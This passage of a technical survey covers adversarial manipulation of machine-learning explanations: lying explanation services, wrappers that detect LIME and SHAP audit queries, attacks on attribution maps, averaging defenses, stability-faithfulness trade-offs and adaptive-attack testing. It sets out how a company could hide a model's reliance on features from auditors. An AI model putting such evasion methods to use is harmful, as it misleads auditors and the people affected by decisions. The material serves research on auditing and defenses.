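Schneider and colleagues prove that some consistent lies cannot be detected from decisions and explanations alone. If a service always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and always gives matching explanations, its output is identical to that of an honest service whose model was trained with the two labels swapped. Detecting the swap requires knowing what a cat looks like.

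They also prove that an auditor can detect one kind of false explanation, which leaves out a feature the model used. If two inputs differ only in a feature that the explanations always omit, and the decisions differ, the model must have used that feature. For example, a lender's explanations are false if they never mention gender but the lender accepts one applicant and rejects another who differs only in gender. Such pairs rarely occur in real data. An auditor can create them by changing one column, but a wrapper may then detect that the altered applicant is a query.

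In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove that a single explanation from a remote service is not enough to tell whether the service is lying. They compare such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and invents a reason.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found a similar limit for individual answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reports a model's answer to a different input. An auditing network then classified each answer as genuine or not, using only that answer and its query. When it received only yes-or-no answers, its AUC stayed at about 0.5, the level of guessing, however much data or computing power it had. KNN-CAD avoids this limit because it compares each answer with many others from the same model.

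Access to the inside of the model helped most. The AUC rose by 0.08 on average when the auditing network also received the model's raw score, and by about another 0.11 when it received the hidden layers. More queries helped too, but only up to about 100 per model. Schneider and colleagues likewise recommend laws that give auditors access to the model, so they can compute the explanations and compare them with those the company supplied.

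## Combining several attribution methods

A defender who controls the network can compute several attributions of the same input and average them. Suppose four methods each assign 80% of their total score to a tumour and 20% to the surrounding tissue. An attack designed for one method moves all of the tumour's score in that attribution to the surrounding tissue but doesn't change the other three. The tumour's share of the average falls from 80% to 60%, so it still stands out. If the attack also moves 30% of the tumour's score to the surrounding tissue in each of the other attributions, the tumour's share falls to 42%, less than that of the surrounding tissue. The defense is therefore weaker when an attack on one method transfers well to the others.

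### The average and the argument for it

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, rescale each map so that its scores add up to 1 and take the plain average of the $J$ maps:

$$\bar E=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}E_j$$

Every map in the average comes from the deployed network, so the defense needs neither retraining nor a smoothed copy.

Their theoretical argument assumes that a true map $\hat E$ exists. The average squared error of the methods then splits into two parts:

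$$\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\hat E\|^2=\|\bar E-\hat E\|^2+\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\bar E\|^2$$

If a pixel's true score is 0.5 and three methods give it 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, their average squared error is 0.07. The average score, 0.6, has a squared error of only 0.01, and the remaining 0.06 is the spread between the methods. The squared error of the average score is never larger than the methods' average squared error, but averaging may not beat the best method, which also gave 0.6 here. If all the methods make the same mistake, the spread is zero and averaging does not reduce the error.

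The first evidence that attacks transfer poorly between attribution methods came from a different kind of attack, which changes the prediction while keeping the map looking normal. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) reports such attacks on four methods. An attack designed for the plain gradient moved the gradient map by an average distance of only 0.04 but moved the CAM map by 0.24, about as far as an attack that ignored the maps (0.22). An attack designed for CAM partly transferred to RTS, a separate network trained to predict maps. It moved the RTS map by 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the attack that ignored maps.

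Rieger and Hansen also found that manipulating an input to change one method's map has a limited effect on another's. When they altered 100 images to make the guided backpropagation maps resemble a target, the LRP maps usually moved much less towards that target. A defender could use this by keeping the choice of method secret, but averaging the maps is meant to work even when the attacker knows everything.

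### Attacking the average itself

Rieger and Hansen averaged the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP. They tested this average on VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet images, using the targeted attack that Dombrowski and colleagues published in 2019. In the main test, the attacker knew the network's weights, the methods and their proportions in the average, and targeted the average directly. Rieger and Hansen used Integrated Gradients only for comparison, because it took about thirty times as much computation.

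They measured how much closer the attack brought each map to the attacker's target, so lower values are better for the defender:

| Map under attack | Rise in Pearson correlation with target | Rise in top-10% intersection with target | Mean squared change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
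| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The average resisted the attack better than any single method, but the attacker still largely succeeded, raising the correlation by 0.54. On a third measure, mean squared error, the average barely improved on the plain gradient (0.89 against 0.92, in the same units).

The attack on the average also changed the image about 30% less than the attack on the plain gradient, and about a third as much as the attack on guided backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen regard the small change as a further sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the attacker could have changed the image more. A fair comparison would have given every attack the same limit on how much it could change the image.

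A second attack gives a better measure of how much of the original map survives. It tried to erase all the scores inside a central square covering a quarter of the image. The attack removed 86% of the square's original score from the averaged map, leaving 14%. It left 6% for the plain gradient, 4% for Integrated Gradients, 2% for guided backpropagation and 1% for LRP.

Averaging three maps takes roughly three backward passes, far fewer than SmoothGrad needs. Rieger and Hansen suspect that mixing different methods smooths the map much as SmoothGrad does, but they did not compare the two.

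### When the methods fail together

All three maps in the average come from a backward pass through the same network, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If $n$ methods have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging three attribution methods with uncorrelated errors cuts the variance by two thirds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 13%, and adding more methods can't cut it by more than 20%. These figures assume random errors, but an attacker will look for changes that push all the attribution maps the same way.

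Attacks on the plain gradient can also alter Integrated Gradients maps. Wang and colleagues attribute this transfer to sharp ridges in the model's output. Two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a ridge have different gradients, and the straight lines from the baseline to each input can also pass through regions with different gradients. Their analysis suggests that attacks transfer less between methods when the model is smoother. The supporting experiment used a single ResNet-50 with standard training and varied only the smoothing of the maps, so the link to the model's own smoothness remains mostly theoretical. If it holds, averaging maps from several methods helps least on sharply curved networks, whose maps are also the easiest to manipulate, and works better alongside low-curvature training.

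Adding methods that do not use gradients should lower the correlation. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), which optimises each method's weight in the combination, reports that query-based methods such as LIME scored much better on robustness than gradient-based ones, and combining the two kinds improved the scores further.

Rieger and Hansen exclude attacks that change the network's weights, which are harder to defend against. They acknowledge that such attacks generalise to all the methods considered in earlier work. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) showed that altering a network could mislead LRP, Grad-CAM and plain gradients while lowering ImageNet accuracy by only about 2%. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), the manipulation targeted only the input gradients but also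 made the SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps unreadable, so averaging the three maps would not have helped. The exclusion matters because Rieger and Hansen motivate their defense partly with the example of a company that hides discriminatory hiring, and such a company could change its own model.

### Multiplying LIME and SHAP scores

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, combine LIME and SHAP to defend against scaffolding. They replicated Slack and colleagues' attack on COMPAS with detectors of varying quality, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed queries and false alarms. LIME held up until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, then failed quickly. SHAP began to weaken at about 0.5 but declined more gradually. They multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping that the combined score will fail as late as LIME and as gradually as SHAP.

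The results were roughly as hoped. SHLIME's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 of the wrapper's detector reached about 0.75, then fell more gradually than LIME's. But a competent attacker's detector performs better than that. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, the detector recognised LIME queries with 99% accuracy.

Multiplying the scores can also hide a feature that one method correctly ranks first when the other method's scores are wrong. Suppose LIME gives race a score of 0.50 and a decoy 0.10, while a wrapper has manipulated the SHAP scores to 0.02 for race and 0.30 for the decoy. The products are 0.01 for race and 0.03 for the decoy, so the decoy ranks first. A plain average would give 0.26 and 0.20 and rank race first. Chauhan and colleagues preferred multiplication because they thought an average would lose information when the two methods diverge. They also describe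 SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but Shapley values can be negative, and the product of two negative scores is positive.

The evidence is limited to one data set and to wrappers built for LIME or SHAP separately. Chauhan and colleagues did not build a wrapper aimed at SHLIME, though they say a fair comparison needs one. They also did not test how well SHLIME explains honest models. Averaging has the same weakness if one wrapper recognises both LIME and SHAP queries. *MESD* (2026), a method for comparing explanations across social groups, still uses a weighted average of SHAP and LIME as a stabiliser.

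### What an averaged map means

The theoretical case for averaging assumes that every method estimates the same true map. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) cast doubt on this assumption in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They prove that eight common methods each fit a simple linear model to the network, but over different sets of altered inputs, so two methods can both be accurate and still disagree. The plain gradient uses inputs extremely close to the original, SmoothGrad uses a cloud of noisy copies, Integrated Gradients uses scaled-down versions of the input, and LIME and KernelSHAP use copies with features removed. They also prove that, when the network is more complex than the linear model, an explanation that fits one set of inputs well must fit some other set badly.

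Averaging scores from different attribution methods can give a result that is hard to interpret. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1 and 0, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Their average, 0.75 and 0.25, still adds up to the output, but it measures neither the effect of moving along a line from the baseline nor the average effect of adding a feature. Some mixtures are easier to interpret. Averaging a plain gradient with a SmoothGrad map, before rescaling, gives a weighted average of gradients, with half the weight on the original input and half on the noisy copies.

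Scores with opposite signs can also cancel out when averaged. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, note that if three methods give a feature $v$, $v$ and $-2v$, the average is zero, although each score marks the feature as important. They instead average the features' ranks and lower a feature's rank when the methods give it different signs. On eight tabular data sets, neither approach was consistently more stable under small random changes. With a common threshold, their ranking was stable for 65% of the bank customers tested, compared with 45% for the plain average. For the dry beans, the ranking was stable in 75% of cases and the plain average in 93%.

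Vascotto and colleagues also require that a combination never be more robust than its most robust member. Rieger and Hansen's result for attacked explanations is a counterexample. The rule also has no mathematical basis, since two maps that move in opposite directions can have a steady average. But in Vascotto and colleagues' data on personal incomes, the combination was only about as stable as its average member. They left the study of attacks for future work.

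In practice, averaging doesn't necessarily make a map less faithful. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), a longer early version of Rieger and Hansen's paper, tests this by deleting the highest-scored regions of ImageNet images. The average matched or beat each individual method on all five networks. It scored 81.1 on ResNet-101, against 77.8 for the best individual method, and 86.6 on VGG-19, against 86.1. However, this average combined five methods, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. The average tested against attacks combined three methods and included neither of those two, so its faithfulness is unknown.

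### Reporting disagreement instead

Averaging attribution methods hides how much they disagree, which may be the most useful sign of an attack. The 2019 version includes a variant that divides each pixel's average score by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, so that pixels on which the methods disagree count for less. Rieger and Hansen did not test this variant as a defense because the division made it hard to attack by optimisation, which does not mean it is robust.

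A defender could also report the disagreement itself. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain recordings, uses the average Spearman correlation between all pairs of $L$ methods:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{2}{L(L-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}$$

If three methods have pairwise correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average correlation is 0.5. If an attack on one map reduces its correlations with the other two to zero and leaves the correlation between those two at 0.6, the average falls to 0.2. *EEG-Xplain* calculates the average correlation from scores already averaged over many recordings, which one manipulated input would barely change. A warning system would therefore have to calculate it separately for each input.

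The alarm threshold must be above zero disagreement, because attribution methods often disagree even without manipulation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation in Krishna and colleagues' experiments was below 0.5.

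A defender therefore needs to know how much the methods' results differ on clean inputs to the same network, and how much each method's results vary between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that sorting numerical features into five or more bins changed LIME's scores no more than running LIME again did. Comparing two single LIME runs could not distinguish a real change of that size from noise.

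When attribution methods disagree unusually strongly, *XALIGN* (2026) recommends showing the region as uncertain instead of giving a single explanation. In its credit example, TreeSHAP and LIME gave several middle and higher age groups negative scores, while KernelSHAP scored them close to neutral. Averaging the scores would have suggested a weak negative effect and hidden the disagreement.

Agreement between attribution methods is much weaker evidence than disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that methods in close agreement can all be wrong, as happens when one wrapper misleads both LIME and SHAP. An attacker who knows that disagreement is being checked can try to change all the maps together, a risk that *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* raised in 2018. A model's owner can go further and train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with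 the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of disagreement between explainers adjustable during training. This is meant to help honest users, but a dishonest owner could use it to avoid detection.

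## When a stable explanation stops being a faithful one

Defenses against input manipulation are designed to keep an attribution the same when the input changes slightly. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that users tend to assume an explanation of one case also holds for similar cases, so they have good reason to want this stability. But if the model treats two similar cases differently, an attribution that stays the same will be wrong about at least one of them.

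### Measuring sensitivity and infidelity

Yeh and colleagues define a measure for each requirement. Sensitivity is the largest change in an attribution $\Phi$ when the input moves by at most $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(\Phi,f,x,r)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

Infidelity is the error in predicting how the output responds to a perturbation. If somebody subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input, multiplying each feature's change by its score gives a prediction of how far the output will fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

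$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top\Phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose two features have scores of 2 and −1, and a perturbation lowers each feature by 0.5. The predicted fall in the output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the output actually falls by 0.8, the squared error is 0.09.

Which attribution has the lowest infidelity depends on the perturbations the tester chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient has the lowest infidelity when the perturbations are tiny changes to single features. Shapley values have the lowest infidelity when the perturbations remove features with KernelSHAP's weights. Low sensitivity alone is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful, because an attribution that is the same for every input has zero sensitivity.

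### A model that changes direction

The function $f(x)=|x|$ shows how stability and faithfulness conflict. At $x=0.05$ its gradient is 1, but SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.5 gives a score of only 0.08. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and about 54% of these are positive, where the slope is 1, while 46% are negative, where it is −1.

The gradient tells a user what happens if $x$ changes by less than 0.05, which is that the output changes by the same amount. The smoothed score is the average slope over a much wider region, where the rises and falls nearly cancel out. The table compares the two scores with an attribution that is always zero:

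| Score at x = 0.05 | Sensitivity, radius 0.1 | Infidelity for changes of ±0.01 | Infidelity for changes of ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Smoothed: 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.000085 | 0.203 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.205 |

For small changes, the gradient predicts the change in output exactly, while the smoothed score predicts less than a tenth of it. For large changes, smoothing halves the infidelity, but a score of zero does almost as well. Moving $x$ by 0.5 in either direction raises the output from 0.05 to about 0.5. The feature therefore matters a great deal, but no single score can represent a rise in both directions. The score of 0.08 is correct as an average slope, but a user would be wrong to conclude from it that the feature hardly matters.

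The gradient's high sensitivity is not an error either. It jumps from 1 to −1 at zero because the model's behaviour reverses there. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that ordinary stability tests count such features of the model as faults in the attribution. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to an example image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. A faithful map should change when the prediction does, so a test that includes these copies gives faithful maps worse scores.

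Their alternative compares an image's map only with those of nearby images that have the same predicted class and nearly the same class score. A generative network, trained separately for each image, produces the nearby images. This removes some unfair comparisons but not the underlying conflict, since the inputs 0.05 and −0.05 have exactly the same output but opposite gradients. The measure also averages over the generated images, so it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by searching for the worst one.

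### When smoothing improves both

Yeh and colleagues also give an example in which smoothing makes an attribution both more stable and more faithful. Their function stays close to the average of two features, $a$ and $b$, but within each narrow strip of inputs it responds to only one of them. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which gives $b$ no credit, even though raising $b$ by 4 raises the output to 18. The gradient is also unstable, switching to (0, 1) at (20, 12.1). Averaging the gradient over a very wide region gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the increase of 2.

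One of their theorems shows that an attribution can't be faithful throughout a neighbourhood if it changes much more than the model does. Let $A$ be the most that the attribution's prediction can change, on average over the perturbations, when the input moves within the radius. Let $B$ and $B'$ be the most that the output can change at the original and the perturbed input. If $A$ is larger than $B+B'$, then somewhere within the radius

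$$\mathrm{INFD}\ \ge\ \left(\frac{A-B-B'}{2}\right)^2$$

For $|x|$ with changes of ±0.5 and a radius of 0.1, the gradient's prediction can change sign, so $A=1$, while $B$ and $B'$ are both 0.1. The infidelity must then be at least 0.16 somewhere nearby. For changes of ±0.01, $A$ is only 0.02 and the theorem gives no lower bound.

Another theorem gives conditions under which smoothing reduces infidelity. The smoothed map's infidelity is at most $C_2/(1-2\sqrt{C_1})$ times the average infidelity of the maps that went into it. $C_1$ is small if the model's response to perturbations varies little across the neighbourhood compared with the errors in the maps' predictions. $C_2$ is small if those errors cancel out. With $C_1=0.04$ and $C_2=0.5$, the factor is 0.83, so smoothing must reduce infidelity. The paper allows $C_1$ to be as high as 0.71, but the proof works only below 0.25, where the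 denominator is positive.

In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues smoothed maps for 50 images per dataset. For MNIST, the perturbations replaced the digit with a noisy black background. For the other datasets, they removed square patches, and the maps were gradients multiplied by the image. The last column shows the infidelity of the attribution that Yeh and colleagues optimised for each test:

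| Dataset | Sensitivity: plain → smoothed | Infidelity: plain → smoothed | Infidelity: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.04 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that smoothing improves both sensitivity and infidelity on every dataset. Their MNIST results clearly support this, but on CIFAR-10 the gradient map's sensitivity did not change, and on ImageNet its infidelity barely changed. The two measures also still conflict somewhat on MNIST, where the optimised attribution was less stable than the smoothed gradient (0.35 against 0.23). As they increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose.

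Two features of the experiment limit what a defender can conclude from it. Yeh and colleagues estimated sensitivity from 50 random neighbours, but an attacker would easily find a neighbour that changes the explanation more. They also measured infidelity with large perturbations. With tiny ones, the plain gradient already minimises infidelity, so smoothing could not have reduced it.

A small user study suggests that a modest fall in infidelity may make no difference to users. Sixteen people saw explanations of two classifiers, one relying on a picture and the other on its caption, and judged which part each classifier used. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, although smoothing had lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. With 32 answers per method, the difference is a single answer, and both results are about what guessing would produce. Participants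 were right 88% of the time with an attribution optimised for removing either the picture or the caption, the same distinction they had to make.

### Proving a trade-off and choosing a balance

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model has robust explanations "for free". For other models, they prove that blurring the model with a kernel, as SmoothGrad does, always makes explanations more robust. However, an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, a trade-off they prove for SmoothGrad. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures support the theory.

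This result seems to contradict Yeh and colleagues' because the two groups measure faithfulness differently. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024), Tan and Tian's measure can amount to the squared distance from the plain gradient. By that standard, the plain gradient is perfectly faithful, and any smoothing that changes it reduces faithfulness. For $|x|$ at 0.05, the plain gradient is 1, so the smoothed score of 0.08 has an error of (1 − 0.08)², or about 0.85. Under Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure, with changes of ±0.5, the same smoothing counts as an improvement.

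"For free" refers only to faithfulness. Hahnemann and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had stable Grad-CAM maps but lost 12 to 17 points of accuracy on clean images. Chen and colleagues also found some evidence against the link itself. When they varied the strength of TRADES, a form of ordinary adversarial training, the explanation loss around an image was about equally flat in all the resulting networks.

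If stability and faithfulness conflict, users can at least choose the balance between them. Tadesse and colleagues' method computes the attribution $E$ that minimises a weighted sum of losses, one for each desired property:

$$E^*=\arg\min_E\ \sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathcal L_i(E;f)$$

The faithfulness loss is the squared distance from the gradient, and the robustness loss is the squared difference between the attributions of similar inputs. The user sets the weights $\lambda_i$. For $|x|$ at the inputs 0.05 and −0.05, the gradients are 1 and −1. If the robustness loss counts the pair once, the weights have this effect:

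| Weight on faithfulness | Weight on robustness | Score at 0.05 | Score at −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Both losses can be zero only if the gradient is the same everywhere, which means that the model is linear.

SmoothGrad's noise level also affects the balance between faithfulness and robustness, but Tadesse and colleagues report that changing it can affect both in unexpected ways. Their own method keeps the attributions of neighbouring inputs consistent by using Gaussian process regression, which treats the gradients as noisy measurements of a smoother function. If the user knows in advance which inputs need explaining, the method can penalise the largest difference between the attributions of those inputs instead of the average. Neither version searches for the altered input an attacker would choose.

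The right weights for faithfulness and robustness depend on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but answered what-if questions better with robust ones. In an audit, the auditor should set the weights, because a company could otherwise use a high weight on robustness to obscure its model's dependence on a feature it would rather not reveal.

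### Changing the explanation or changing the model

Smoothing only the explanation leaves the deployed model unchanged, but the smoothed map describes a blurred version of that model, which can behave quite differently. At $x=0.05$, the function $|x|$ outputs 0.05, but its average over noise of 0.5 is 0.40. The score of 0.08 is exactly right for the averaged function, but the original model still makes the decisions.

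Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the discrepancy between the two models' explanations the explanation gap. They measure it by how much fine detail each map contains:

$$\mathrm{EF}=\int\omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Here $S(\omega)$ is the strength of the map's variation at spatial frequency $\omega$, so a speckled map has a higher value than a smooth one. The gap is the difference between the values for the original and the blurred model. It can show how much detail smoothing has removed, but two maps with equally fine detail have no gap even if they highlight different objects.

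Their remedy is to train the network with a rounded version of ReLU. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, the plain gradient maps contained less fine detail on average as the activation became rounder. These maps need no smoothing afterwards, so they describe the network that makes the predictions.

Yeh and colleagues show why changing the model can improve stability and faithfulness together. Low curvature limits not only how far a gradient map can move but also its infidelity. If the norm of the Hessian is at most $L$ throughout the neighbourhood, the plain gradient satisfies

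$$ \mathrm{INFD}\le\frac{L^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[\|I\|^4\big]$$

With $L=2$ and perturbations of length 0.5, the limit is 0.125. Halving the curvature halves the limit on sensitivity and quarters the limit on infidelity.

The gradient map's infidelity was 2.42 on a standard MNIST network and 0.36 on an adversarially trained one. This drop does not show that the map describes the second network better. Infidelity is a squared error in the output, so it also falls when the output reacts less to every perturbation. The optimised attribution's infidelity fell too, from 0.46 to 0.06, so the gradient map's infidelity was five to six times as high as the optimised attribution's in both networks.

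The improvement in sensitivity, from 2.32 to 0.21, is also uncertain. Yeh and colleagues write that they scaled every map to length 1, and two such maps can't be more than 2 apart, so a sensitivity of 2.32 should be impossible. Their main results give 0.56 for what appears to be the same standard network. If that is the right baseline, adversarial training still reduced sensitivity by more than half.

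Even a perfectly faithful attribution map of a retrained network explains only that network. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant, retrains its model to make the attributions stable, and then explains the rejection with the new model. The attribution may accurately describe how the new model handles the application, but the old model made the decision, so the lender has to keep the old model to explain the rejection.

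Most faithfulness tests would not reveal this problem, because they compare a map with the network that produced it. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) reports that explanations from networks trained with R2ET, the method that widens the gaps between feature scores, were about as faithful as those from other networks on three such tests. It also describes a way to stay closer to the original model, which is to retrain an existing network for at most ten epochs and stop early if its top-ranked features begin to differ too much from the original ones or its accuracy drops too far.

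Training on attributions can also change the attribution map more than it changes what the network relies on. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues, such as a coloured square in the corner. Penalising attribution outside the clothing, or aligning the map with the clothing, increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points when the cues no longer matched the labels. Altering the training images, for example by removing the background, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A more plausible map or better accuracy did not reliably mean a more faithful explanation.

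### How the choice of test affects the result

Whether a defense preserves faithfulness also depends on which test the defender uses. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common tests, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when only the highlighted features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when only those features are missing.

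Suppose a classifier gives the film review "a masterpiece, never boring" a 90% probability of being positive. One explanation highlights "masterpiece" and another highlights "never":

| Highlighted word | Probability with only that word | Probability without that word |
|---|---|---|
| "masterpiece" | 90% | 80% |
| "never" | 50% | 50% |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure something true about the classifier, but they favor different explanations here. "Masterpiece" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because that word alone keeps the probability at 90%. "Never" is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability by 40 points, while removing "masterpiece" lowers it by 10.

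The same issue affects the evidence on smoothing. The median-based smoothing of Gan and colleagues did better in tests on noisy images than on clean ones, and results on noisy versions of three tests for text also favoured it. But the method computes attributions from noisy copies of the input, which gives it an advantage in tests that also use noisy copies.

Shanklin and colleagues compare eight tests and conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves several choices open: what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. They argue that the explanation's intended use should guide these choices.

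Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Under the official guidance, the reasons must relate only to factors that the credit-scoring system scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to adopting one particular faithfulness test, and that the legal setting justifies only some of the choices in that test.

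The guidance is a reason to avoid conditional Shapley values, which can attribute part of a score to a feature the model never uses, and it can also be a reason to avoid smoothing. Suppose a model subtracts 50 points from applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income. An applicant at 40.1% loses 50 points, and one at 39.9% loses none. If the lender averaged the attributions over noisy copies of each application, debt would appear to lower both applicants' scores by about 25 points. The explanation would be stable, but if the lender refused the second applicant for some other reason, the notice could wrongly cite debt, which had not lowered that applicant's score.

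## Testing defenses against attackers who know them

A defense that keeps attributions stable and faithful in its developers' tests can still fail in use, because an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense, can design an attack to get around it. Defenders should assume such an attacker, since most defenses are published and the rest are hard to keep secret. A test against an attacker who doesn't know the defense shows only that the defense stops one existing attack.

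Defenses meant to protect predictions have a long record of such failures. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six completely and one partly with attacks designed for each. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. So even an adaptive test may use an attack that is too weak.

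Some of the defenses that failed relied on attributions. SentiNet protects image classifiers from backdoors by using Grad-CAM to find the trigger that caused a suspicious prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes a backdoor that also makes Grad-CAM highlight a different region, so SentiNet checks the wrong part of the image.

Researchers have much less experience testing defenses of explanations. By 2023, hardly anyone except a few developers testing their own defenses had tried attacks designed to get around them. Baniecki and Biecek overstated this when they wrote that year that nobody had yet explored such attacks.

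### How a weak attack makes a defense look strong

Most attacks are searches that compute how the attribution responds to each pixel, change the image slightly in the most damaging direction, and repeat. A defense can interfere with the search without making the attribution more stable.

A defense can appear robust because it hides the gradients that guide an attacker's search, a flaw that Athalye and colleagues found in seven of the nine defenses they examined. Suppose a defense displays each pixel as important if its score is above 0.5 and as unimportant otherwise. A pixel with a score of 0.48 is displayed as unimportant, and a tiny change to the image doesn't alter that. The displayed map therefore has a gradient of zero, which gives a gradient-based search no direction to follow. But an attacker who works on the underlying score only has to raise it by a little over 0.02 for the pixel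 to be displayed as important.

Ordinary ReLU networks hinder gradient-based attacks on gradient maps because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. An undefended network can therefore look robust, so researchers usually run the search on a copy that uses softplus in place of ReLU. Random noise can also hinder the search. If each SmoothGrad map uses new noisy copies of the input, a search that relies on a single draw partly follows the noise.

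The other common fault is stopping the attack too early. Suppose each step closes 4% of the remaining distance to the attacker's target map on an undefended network, but only 2% on a defended one. After 50 steps, the attack has closed 87% of the distance on the undefended network and 64% on the defended one, so the defense looks useful. After 500 steps, it has closed more than 99.9% on both. This matters in practice because Hahnemann and colleagues' attacks on Grad-CAM kept improving for at least 200 steps.

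A few checks can expose an attack whose search is failing. A working search should do more damage than random changes of the same size, and the damage should grow when the limit on the change is raised. With no limit, the search should nearly always succeed. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, report that random changes can look as damaging as the standard attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues. They conclude that the usual similarity measures are too strict. But the result could also mean that the standard attacks search poorly, in which case many defenses have passed tests against weak attacks.

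### What each defense was tested against

Baniecki and Biecek's list of defenses does not record whether the attacker in each test knew about the defense. The table below adds that information from the original experiments. It leaves out certificates, since a valid proof covers every attack within its radius.

The first column follows Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK*, which sorts defenses by where they act in a machine-learning system. That scheme has no separate category for defenses that change the queries of LIME and SHAP, so these appear under explanation methods. A "fixed attack" is an existing type of attack that nobody redesigned to counter the defense, though for trained networks it still used the defended network's gradients.

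| Where it acts | Defense | Tested by | Hardest test | Limits of that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Softplus for the map only | Dombrowski and colleagues | Attacker who knew | Mostly fewer steps than against ordinary maps |
| Explanation method | SmoothGrad, Uniform Gradient | Wang and colleagues | Attacker who knew | 50 steps |
| Explanation method | MeTFA | Gan and colleagues | Attacker who knew | Attacker also had to manipulate the undefended map |
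| Explanation method | Average of three maps | Rieger and Hansen | Attacker who knew | No common limit on the change to the image |
| Explanation method | CTGAN-LIME | Saito and colleagues | Attacker who knew | Three small data sets |
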